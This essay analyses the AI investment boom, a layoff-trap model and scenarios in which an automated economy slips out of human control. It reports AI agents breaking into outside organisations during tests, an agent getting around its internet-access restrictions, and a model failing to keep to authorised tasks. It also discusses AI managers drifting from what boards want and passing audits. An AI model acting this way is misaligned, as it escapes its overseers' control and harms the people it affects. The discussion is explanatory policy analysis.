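The companies that build data centres are spending even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. By late October, Meta was also aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

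### Valuations and circular financing

A high valuation can help a company grow into it. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling 5% of its shares. If investors think it is worth $2 trillion, the same 5% brings in $100 billion, which buys twice as much computing. If the extra computing leads to a better model and more customers, the higher valuation will look more reasonable. Soros described the same pattern in property, where easy credit raised the value of the collateral that justified the credit.

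The feedback also works in reverse. According to the Reuters article *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, some unnamed current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier. The fall followed an investor event at which the company disclosed some of its finances. Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate the effect of the third-quarter results at only about 4%. It is hard to tell which estimate is closer until the shares trade publicly.

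Critics also worry that some of the industry's revenue is circular. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid either company. If investors value the chip maker at 20 times its profit and expect such sales to continue, its market value rises by $120 billion, and it can easily finance another deal.

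Lending or giving customers the money to buy a product is an old practice, and it can be sound. The laboratory receives the chips, and if it uses them to earn money from outside customers, everyone can be paid. If those customers never appear, the chip maker loses both its sales and the value of its shares in the laboratory.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts give the criticism some support. The company has not filed them publicly, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, a major shareholder. Those payments were larger than OpenAI's revenue, so some of the money must have come from investors or lenders.

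The criticism applies less to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, because its revenue was nearly twice its computing costs. But its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue over nine months. If any of them pay for Claude with investors' money rather than their own earnings, the revenue from those customers also depends on the boom.

### Does AI research already sustain itself?

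AI companies say their models are taking over a growing part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based these figures on ratings made by its own models. In July OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

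Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed list of tasks and people spent all their time on the rest, the work would go about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35), provided nothing else slowed it down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how fast is fast enough. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

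return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a company needs to train a model of a given standard. They estimate the three quantities as follows:

- **Return to research.** Efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
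- **Response of capability to efficiency.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units.
- **Response of research to capability.** This is the least certain. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

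They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points over the same period, so the reported gain was about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

At 9%, the product is about 0.56, which is a loop gain measured in proportions. Tripling efficiency would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.9, but effort would need to triple for the process to sustain itself. Progress would continue but slow down unless companies kept adding researchers and chips.

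Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the engineers' own estimate. If the true gain was twofold, the product falls to 0.28. But efficiency may be growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, according to one estimate they list. That change alone would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and a fourfold gain would pass it. They also expect the response of research to keep rising as models improve. Their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends heavily on numbers that only the laboratories can supply.

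It also covers only the research part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds an economic route, in which better models bring in money that buys more computing and data. The two contributions add up, so if research supplies 0.56, the economic route needs to supply only 0.44. A company could therefore be in an accelerating loop even if its models cannot speed up research enough by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the economic route's contribution, and they expect this route to work more slowly.

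### Chips, electricity and neighbours

A single company that doubles its budget can buy about twice as many chips, because its order hardly affects their price. But if every company doubles its spending while the supply of chips rises by 40%, the average price rises by 43% and each company gets only 40% more chips. Higher prices encourage chip makers to expand, as in Hayek's tin market, but new factories and power supplies take years to build.

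So far the supply of computing has kept growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year. They also describe several ways a lack of computing could still slow research. An AI model may generate a hundred ideas for improving training, but researchers have to test them on real chips to find out which ones work. Some improvements help only when training a much larger model, so they would be of little use without more computing.

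Opposition from local residents also limits construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in one year. Cancellations would matter more if opposition spread to the places with the most spare electricity.

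### Ten firms and a layoff trap

The boom also depends on other businesses buying AI, often to save on wages. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that companies can replace too many workers even if they all understand the consequences. A company that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, and other companies lose most of those sales.

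Suppose ten identical firms can each save 30 by automating. Each firm that automates reduces demand by 50, spread equally across the ten, so every firm loses 5.

| Firms that automate | Change in profit for each of them | Change for each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +25 | −5 | −20 |
| 5 | +5 | −25 | −100 |
| 9 | −15 | −45 | −180 |
| 10 | −20 | – | −200 |

Each of the ten firms is 25 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. For example, if the other nine have automated, the last firm loses 45 if it holds out and 20 if it joins them. So all ten automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. They could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

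One company that owned all ten firms would not automate, because for each firm it automated, it would save 30 and lose 50. More competition makes the problem worse in this model, since each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

The model has several important assumptions:

- The firms are identical, belong to one industry and make their decisions once, at the same time.
- Displaced workers do not recover all of their lost income.
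- Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, while owners spend nothing on them.
- Wages stay the same, and automation cuts costs without increasing output.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of these assumptions. Falling wages, spending by owners and profit-sharing with workers can each shrink the problem, but under most conditions they do not remove it. If AI also increases output, firms automate even more, because each hopes to take customers from the others.

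If AI is cheap enough, the owners escape this all-or-nothing trap, though displaced workers still lose their income. In the ten-firm example, a worker earns $100, AI does the same work for $70, and a displaced worker finds no other income. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, so each lost job saves $30 but removes $50 of sales, and the owners lose $20 per job when all ten firms automate. If AI cost $30 instead, each lost job would save $70, and the owners would gain $20 per job even if all ten firms automated.

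In the more realistic version, some jobs are harder to automate than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage and displaced workers recover 30% of their income. A single owner would still automate some jobs, but firms in a very competitive industry would automate twice as many.

One objection is that money lost to one industry may still be spent elsewhere. Owners may spend their higher profits on other things, and firms that buy AI help pay for data centres, whose builders spend their wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others, so a model of a single industry may understate the damage. Which effect is larger depends on where the savings go. The model also leaves out interest rate cuts, which a central bank could use to support spending.

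Another objection is that earlier technologies eventually created new jobs. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, the model would imply that firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but point out that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

Their remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose. In the example the tax is 45, so a firm that automated alone would lose 20. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but it would not change any firm's reason to automate.

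A tax on AI use would not necessarily have the same effect. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. It would apply to final consumers but not to sales between businesses. A bank that replaced its back-office staff with AI would pay nothing, so the surcharge could raise revenue but would not tax the decision to replace workers, which causes the problem in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model.

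### What has happened to jobs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports of more than 100,000 layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half of the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such statements alone are weak evidence, because a company may prefer to credit AI rather than admit that it hired too many people.

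Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. But in August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Both results can be true, because fewer openings for young programmers would hardly change total employment at most firms.

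None of this is evidence of the layoff trap. The trap would show up as falling profits in industries that have automated heavily and cut many jobs, since cost savings should otherwise raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the scale at which this would be visible, and that they are describing a vulnerability, not a current crisis.

### The Citrini scenario

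In February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which AI layoffs and falling consumer spending make each other worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite it as an example of the view that this process would not stop on its own. Some American shares fell after the scenario spread, and commentators linked the fall to it.

If they were right, a scenario about 2028 changed share prices in 2026. But investors may have been reacting to other news, such as tariffs or new AI products, and the scenario may only have given them a reason to sell shares they already doubted. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the companies named in the scenario with similar companies that weren't, in the first hours after publication. Tariff news should affect both groups, while the scenario should hit the named companies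 harder.

If the scenario did move prices, that could make the crisis it describes either more or less likely. A software company whose shares have fallen might cut staff and buy AI to restore its profits, which would help the forecast come true. But if investors became nervous about AI as a whole, laboratories would find it harder to raise money and automation would slow down. The forecast would then be partly self-defeating, like the prediction that leads a hospital to give a patient extra care.

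### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company in the ten-firm example would reason the same way, because holding back alone would cost it money and would not stop the others.

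Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year:

- **July and August.** During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- **August.** Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.
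- **September.** An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.
- **Late September.** OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

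These decisions show that a single company can stop, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that it would stop to prevent harm to other people. After a break-in, the company whose agents did it faces most of the lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. If a firm in the ten-firm example had to bear 40 of the 50 in damage itself, it would lose 10 by going ahead, so it would stop without any agreement. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted before that model had caused a public incident. But OpenAI shelved it after a summer of incidents with other models, when another would have been especially damaging to the company.

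Money was probably not the main obstacle to a longer pause, at least for Anthropic. It spent about $17 billion on operations in the first half of 2026, so its cash would have lasted nearly four years at that rate with no revenue. Its commitments to buy computing would have shortened that period. Its slower growth in the third quarter also suggests that customers respond quickly when a rival has a better model.

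In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down by itself. He says Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

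This is consistent with believing that one company's restraint would achieve little, though a critic could call it hypocritical. It is also convenient, because a company can keep earning money while it waits for everyone else. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart while no industry-wide agreement exists. Competition law could make such an agreement harder to reach, because rivals that jointly limit what they produce may be restraining trade. Companies would therefore probably want a government to approve it first.

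On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and does not set a pace for development. Auditors might still make promises easier to check, and a company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rivals have done so too. But in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, a firm would go ahead even if it knew all its rivals would hold back, because nobody charges it for the damage it does to them.

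## Scenarios in which an automated economy escapes human control

A company that refuses to automate may lose money without stopping its rivals from automating. Some researchers think this pressure to automate could eventually put most of the economy beyond human control, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Nobody can test this scenario by experiment, but researchers can check its premises one at a time.

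### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story called the Production Web. ("Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world.) It goes as follows:

1. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
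2. Firms that rely heavily on the software pull ahead and the others fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. The most automated firms negotiate faster, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. With robotic factories, they can supply everything they need.
4. One firm develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous payoffs.
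5. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have shown them what the firms were doing.
6. People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content.
7. People finally agree that the firms' aims threaten human survival, but by then the firms are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

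Each firm aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry, but its real aims are whatever its software learned in training, and nobody can read them. The low prices matter because regulators enforcing competition law look mainly for harm to consumers. A regulator searching for prices above the competitive level would find none.

### The same steps with different actors

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and one of these organisations gives away houses, which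 makes opposition unpopular.

All the versions end the same way. They illustrate what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue regardless of which actors carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend alone.

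A control loop corrects departures from the course of such a process. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure. If one firm slows down so that people can check its decisions, its customers move to faster firms and the economy keeps automating. This is a damping loop, like the one that returned the simulated sellers' prices to a high level after a cut.

If this is right, fixing one company or one AI system will achieve little. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as building AI systems that care about human survival. He also thinks some robust processes could be useful, such as competition between organisations to find better ways of regulating AI.

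The variants show that the story doesn't depend on which jobs are automated first. They are much weaker evidence that the story will come true, because Critch wrote all of them to reach the same ending, with somebody taking each necessary step. None includes a case in which the largest economies agree to keep people in charge of banks, for example, and keep to the agreement.

### How strong is the pressure to automate?

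A reviewer of Critch's post objected that it assumes firms always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Suppose that having people check important decisions costs 2% of revenue. A supermarket with a 3% profit margin would lose two thirds of its profit, but a software company with a 30% margin could easily afford it.

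Critch's story could still hold despite this objection if the advantage of automating lasts. A firm that grows by 10% a year will be about four times as large after 30 years as one that started at the same size and grew by 5%. The slower firm could lose most of its influence without going bankrupt, though people would also have had a long time to change the rules.

Employment rules create some of the pressure to replace workers with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. A government could narrow this gap with taxes, but AI's other advantages would be harder to remove. For example, a company can copy a trained model but not an experienced employee.

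Expectations may add to the pressure to automate. If firms expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train people for it, and young people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more necessary. This would be a performative prediction, and it could take effect before AI can do the job well.

### The ascended economy

The idea of an economy without people is older than Critch's story. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customers want to drive their children to football practice.

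In one scenario, a company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots because each change is profitable. An automated investment fund then buys its shares, and the company starts making batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories without serving anyone.

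In Alexander's simplest version, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand indefinitely, even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then gives a good reason to doubt that such loops would form. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should exist to satisfy some human demand. Nobody would deliberately pay for a loop that serves no one. He concludes that such a loop would have to form by accident, and his example is the book about flies.

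Accidents could also build up along a supply chain. Suppose each company serves its customer's aims 99% as well as the customer would like, and the losses multiply. After 100 companies, only about 37% of the original aim would remain. Real losses may not multiply like this, because a customer who receives the wrong product can complain or switch to another supplier.

The loop between the two sellers of the book ended when one of them intervened. The steel company's owners would also have a reason to intervene if the company sent them robots instead of dividends. An economy without people therefore requires owners who cannot intervene or who want growth for its own sake. The circular deals between chip makers and AI laboratories do not meet this condition, because their investors still expect outside customers to pay eventually.

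Alexander did not expect this future himself. He thought AI would probably become superintelligent in a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

### Would AI that serves its owners prevent the outcome?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in the comments on Critch's post. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he defined intent alignment as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". He argued that the Production Web would not end in disaster if the companies' AI systems were aligned in this sense.

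Competition gives companies a reason to produce and invest, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. An aligned company could automate completely, trade with other automated companies and invest as efficiently as any rival, but it would still pay its shareholders when they asked. Its AI chief executive would warn the board long before food and oxygen ran short, and if they did run short, the company would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

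Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board would prefer all companies to keep these meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. The ten firms in the layoff example face the same problem.

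Christiano did not accept that such an AI was nearly aligned. He considered a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a standard example of misalignment. This part of the disagreement is largely about what "aligned" means, since both agreed that the companies in the story eventually stop doing what their owners want.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it would be to stay in control. Critch argued that the most production-minded groups in rival countries would end up cooperating and overwhelm everyone else. Christiano questioned why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business to one that charged for them. Critch answered that automated companies might agree to charge one another less when both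 would benefit, but aligned companies could make the same deals.

Christiano's reply is a convincing argument against the idea that competition alone would destroy companies' owners. But it is reassuring only if alignment is solved, and he did not expect the market to solve it reliably. He thought businesses might be satisfied with misaligned systems that seemed to perform well and passed their audits.

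His reply also protects owners better than it protects everyone else. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. An AI that faithfully maximised the share price would do the same. The pollution is an externality, and its victims may own no shares.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems by being needed, as well as through deliberate choices such as voting or deciding what to buy.

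| System | Why it has needed people | How AI could change this | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers produce goods and spend their wages on them | AI does the work and makes more of the spending decisions | Wages, and the power to strike or boycott |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that destroys its followers tends to die out | AI systems create, select and spread ideas, sometimes among themselves | A limit on how harmful a successful idea can be |
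| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI profits provide the taxes, and AI does administrative and security work | The power to refuse orders, protest effectively or revolt |

In the United States, household spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed around 60% for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

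The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because automated companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small cultural example from 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became available for training later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from another company. This shows that a pattern in AI output can reappear in later models through training data, but people did most of the sharing, because they found Sydney entertaining.

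*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that losing influence over culture would be especially dangerous because people might not notice. Culture shapes what people want, so they could come to like the culture that replaced theirs. This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test. If both satisfaction and dissatisfaction count as evidence that AI has captured a culture, no survey could count against the claim. Sahoo proposes an index that would track how much widely seen content people create and how often people, rather than AI, decide what spreads. That would be more useful, though a film whose director used AI would be difficult to classify.

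The premise that systems serve people because they need them is only partly true. Slave economies depended heavily on the labour of people they treated brutally. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work or cooperation. Conversely, rich countries look after many people who cannot work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence has limited how badly a system can treat people before it collapses, not that it guarantees good treatment. They add that nobody has seen an advanced society without this limit.

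### Ownership

People could stay in control by owning the automated companies. Alexander thought people would always be the "stockholders of last resort", because even if companies own other companies, the chain of ownership should end with a person. Governments could also give every citizen some shares.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison of today's capital owners with the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but they lost influence to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster. The comparison supports the idea that today's owners could lose relative power, but many aristocrats stayed wealthy, and they were overtaken by other people rather than by AI systems.

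How much owners lose depends on how much of their returns they spend. Christiano estimated that a person who saves 95% of their returns, when the average is 99%, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest assumption, that the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of returns saved, the loss is closer to a third.

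But most people spend far more than 5%, and Christiano himself put the global savings rate at about 25%. The table applies the same assumption to people whose rivals save everything and become 10,000 times richer.

| Share of returns people save | Growth in their wealth | Their wealth relative to rivals', compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 6,300-fold | 63% |
| 75% | 1,000-fold | 10% |
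| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

In the last row, people are ten times richer but have lost nearly all their relative economic power. Whether they are safe depends on what they need to buy. Food might become cheaper, but land could become more expensive as the rivals who want it get richer. Christiano thought that preserving a habitable environment would cost very little compared with the size of the economy. He also noted that taxes usually move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than differences in saving would move in the other direction.

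These calculations assume that property rights hold. Shares protect their owner only while courts can enforce the owner's rights and the company obeys the courts. People who own no shares depend on the government to tax those who do, so ownership cannot protect most people unless the government remains accountable to them.

### Voting

People would keep their votes even if nobody needed their labour. Pensioners are an encouraging example, because most have stopped working but politicians still compete for their support.

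Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that elections work partly because governments need cooperation from citizens, officials and soldiers. A president who ignores an election result needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Automated police and soldiers would refuse only if somebody had designed them to. Pensioners vote in states that need many other people, so their influence doesn't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

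The closest historical evidence for these scenarios comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of powerful groups and have less reason to listen to everyone else. Norway is only a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its citizens and relies on them as officials and soldiers. Its history suggests that strong institutions could survive a change in the source of a government's revenue, especially if people build them before the change.

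Elections could also continue while losing much of their effect. If AI systems drafted laws too complex for politicians to understand, voters could replace the politicians without changing much. A legislature could resist this by refusing to pass laws its members cannot explain, but it would have to accept slower decisions.

### Can one system rescue another?

Economies, cultures and states normally restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread a loss of human influence from one to the others. A company that replaces its workers can spend part of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising to make automation popular. Tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and attitudes for decades.

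Government intervention can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages. But citizens who once funded the government now depend on it, and it can threaten to cut their payments.

Whether losses spread or fade depends on how strongly a loss in one system affects the others, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that human influence over the economy falls by 10 points, and that every loss in one system causes a loss 40% as large in each connected system in the next round.

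| Connected systems | Loop gain | Total points lost across them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and state | 0.4 | About 17 |
| Economy, state and culture | 0.8 | 50 |
| All three, with resistance that wins back 30% of each loss in the next round | 0.5 | 20 |
| All three, with 50% spreading to each of the others and no resistance | 1 | Grows without limit |

Connecting a third system triples the damage, but moderate resistance reverses most of that increase.

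Resistance is what Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds missing. He objects that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback and show societies sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He calls them technologically deterministic because technology drives the story and people mostly adapt. He asks for explicit social mechanisms, including these:

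- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail.
- **Mobilisation.** People organise against AI, and others organise in its favour.
- **Lock-in.** Early choices become expensive to reverse.
- **Different speeds.** Countries adopt AI at different rates and under different rules.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people grow fond of AI systems, while others resist because they feel pushed.

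Jedlička thinks that people's expectations of very advanced AI could cause sudden upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives. The local campaigns that have already stopped some American data centres are a small example of the resistance he has in mind.

His charge is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss checks and balances, explain why these might fail, and say that people can still intervene. But they spend much more effort explaining how resistance could fail than considering how strong it might be. Jedlička's mechanisms show that following one trend to its end leaves out many plausible futures, but they do not show that the scenario is unlikely, since lock-in and attachment to AI could make it worse.

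*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that spend so much on visible crises that they lose the experts who could challenge automated decisions. In the simulation, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a way to contest decisions delay that point to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts based on observed institutions.

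### Regulation

Governments could require that humans, not AI systems, make certain decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Alexander doubted that such rules would work on companies without offices or employees. He imagined an automated ride-sharing service that takes payment in digital currency and pays strangers to run its software. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running.

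A production web would be easier to find than a ride-sharing app, because it needs mines, factories and electricity. Inspectors can visit a factory, and a government can cut off its power. Critch's best answer to this objection is that by the time people wanted to shut the factories down, they would depend on them for food and other necessities. Governments would therefore have to regulate the firms while people could still manage without them, when the firms might look entirely beneficial.

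Competition between countries is a more serious obstacle, because a country that limits AI may grow more slowly than one that doesn't and lose companies to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules to work mainly as temporary measures, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by avoiding it.

Carl Shulman, another commenter on Critch's post, thought a few governments could solve this problem. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over 40% of the world's output, and he considered them few enough to negotiate an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it. If their AI advisers honestly warned that everyone was about to die, leaders would have a strong personal reason to act, as they have had with nuclear weapons.

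Shulman's argument applies best to dangers that leaders can see coming. If they lose influence slowly, there may never be a moment when an adviser can say that disaster is close, and leaders might benefit from the earlier stages. Shulman also accepted that the United States and China could knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. The recent pauses at AI companies were too short to show whether countries could sustain restraint for decades.

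### What has happened and what would change the assessment

Companies already use AI to make decisions, states compete over AI, and some firms say they have cut jobs because of AI. These facts support the early steps of the scenarios. But the evidence on lost jobs is mixed, and automated companies still depend on customers, staff, courts and human owners. No economy has run without people, so the later steps are extrapolation.

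In the comments on his post, Critch gave at least a 10% chance this century that countries would compete their way into human extinction by giving up control of their technology. According to Kulveit and colleagues, in 2024 he put the chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out at 50%. The two estimates are for differently defined outcomes, and neither comes from a measured rate.

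Evidence about individual premises would be more useful:

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must automate major decisions to survive | Those that keep people in charge steadily lose customers | Such companies stay competitive for many years |
| Automated companies can do without human customers | A growing share of their output never contributes to anything people buy | Their sales still follow household spending |
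| Owners lose control | Boards try to stop AI managers and fail | Boards routinely overrule them at little cost |
| States that need citizens less will serve them less | Rights or services shrink as AI profits replace taxes on wages | Both hold up as taxes on wages fall |
| Losses in one system spread to others | Automated companies successfully lobby against limits on automation | Job losses lead voters to pass limits that last |

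No single statistic would show whether people are losing influence over the economy. A fall in labour's share of income might mean that they are, or that they own more company shares and work less. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make.

Economic growth and low prices would be poor evidence that people still controlled the economy, because the Production Web would produce them too. Companies and governments could test this better by occasionally stopping an important automated system and doing its work without it. If these tests became more expensive every year, people would be losing the ability to change how the economy runs, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

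## What the cases share, and whether anyone chose the outcomes

The cases have little in common except that in each one, people or programs reacted to a price, or to a view count that served as a price, and their reactions shaped the next decision.

| Case | What the software learned | What came back | Time for one trip | Effect of the loop | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-price estimates | Home values | List prices and sale prices | Weeks or months | Damped errors | Zillow kept the estimates but stopped buying homes |
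| Flash crash | Probably little, since most rules were fixed | The E-mini's price and trading volume | Seconds or less | Reinforced the fall | Probably a five-second pause in trading |
| Shop and petrol prices | In simulations, that price cuts bring retaliation | Rivals' prices | One round of pricing | Damped price cuts, so prices stayed high | Nothing yet |
| Rents | What tenants would pay, partly from competitors' leases | Rents in new leases | A day for a recommendation, often a year for a lease | Allegedly reinforced rises | Lawsuits and settlements |
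| Social media feeds | Which posts users react to | Views, replies and advertising revenue | Seconds for ranking, months for publishers | Probably reinforced hostile posts | Facebook reduced some weights |
| AI investment boom | Coding and research | Revenue and company valuations | Months | Reinforced investment | Short pauses at two companies |
| Automated economy (a scenario) | How to run firms profitably | Prices, profits and market share | Years in most versions | Damps attempts to slow automation | Nothing, in the stories |

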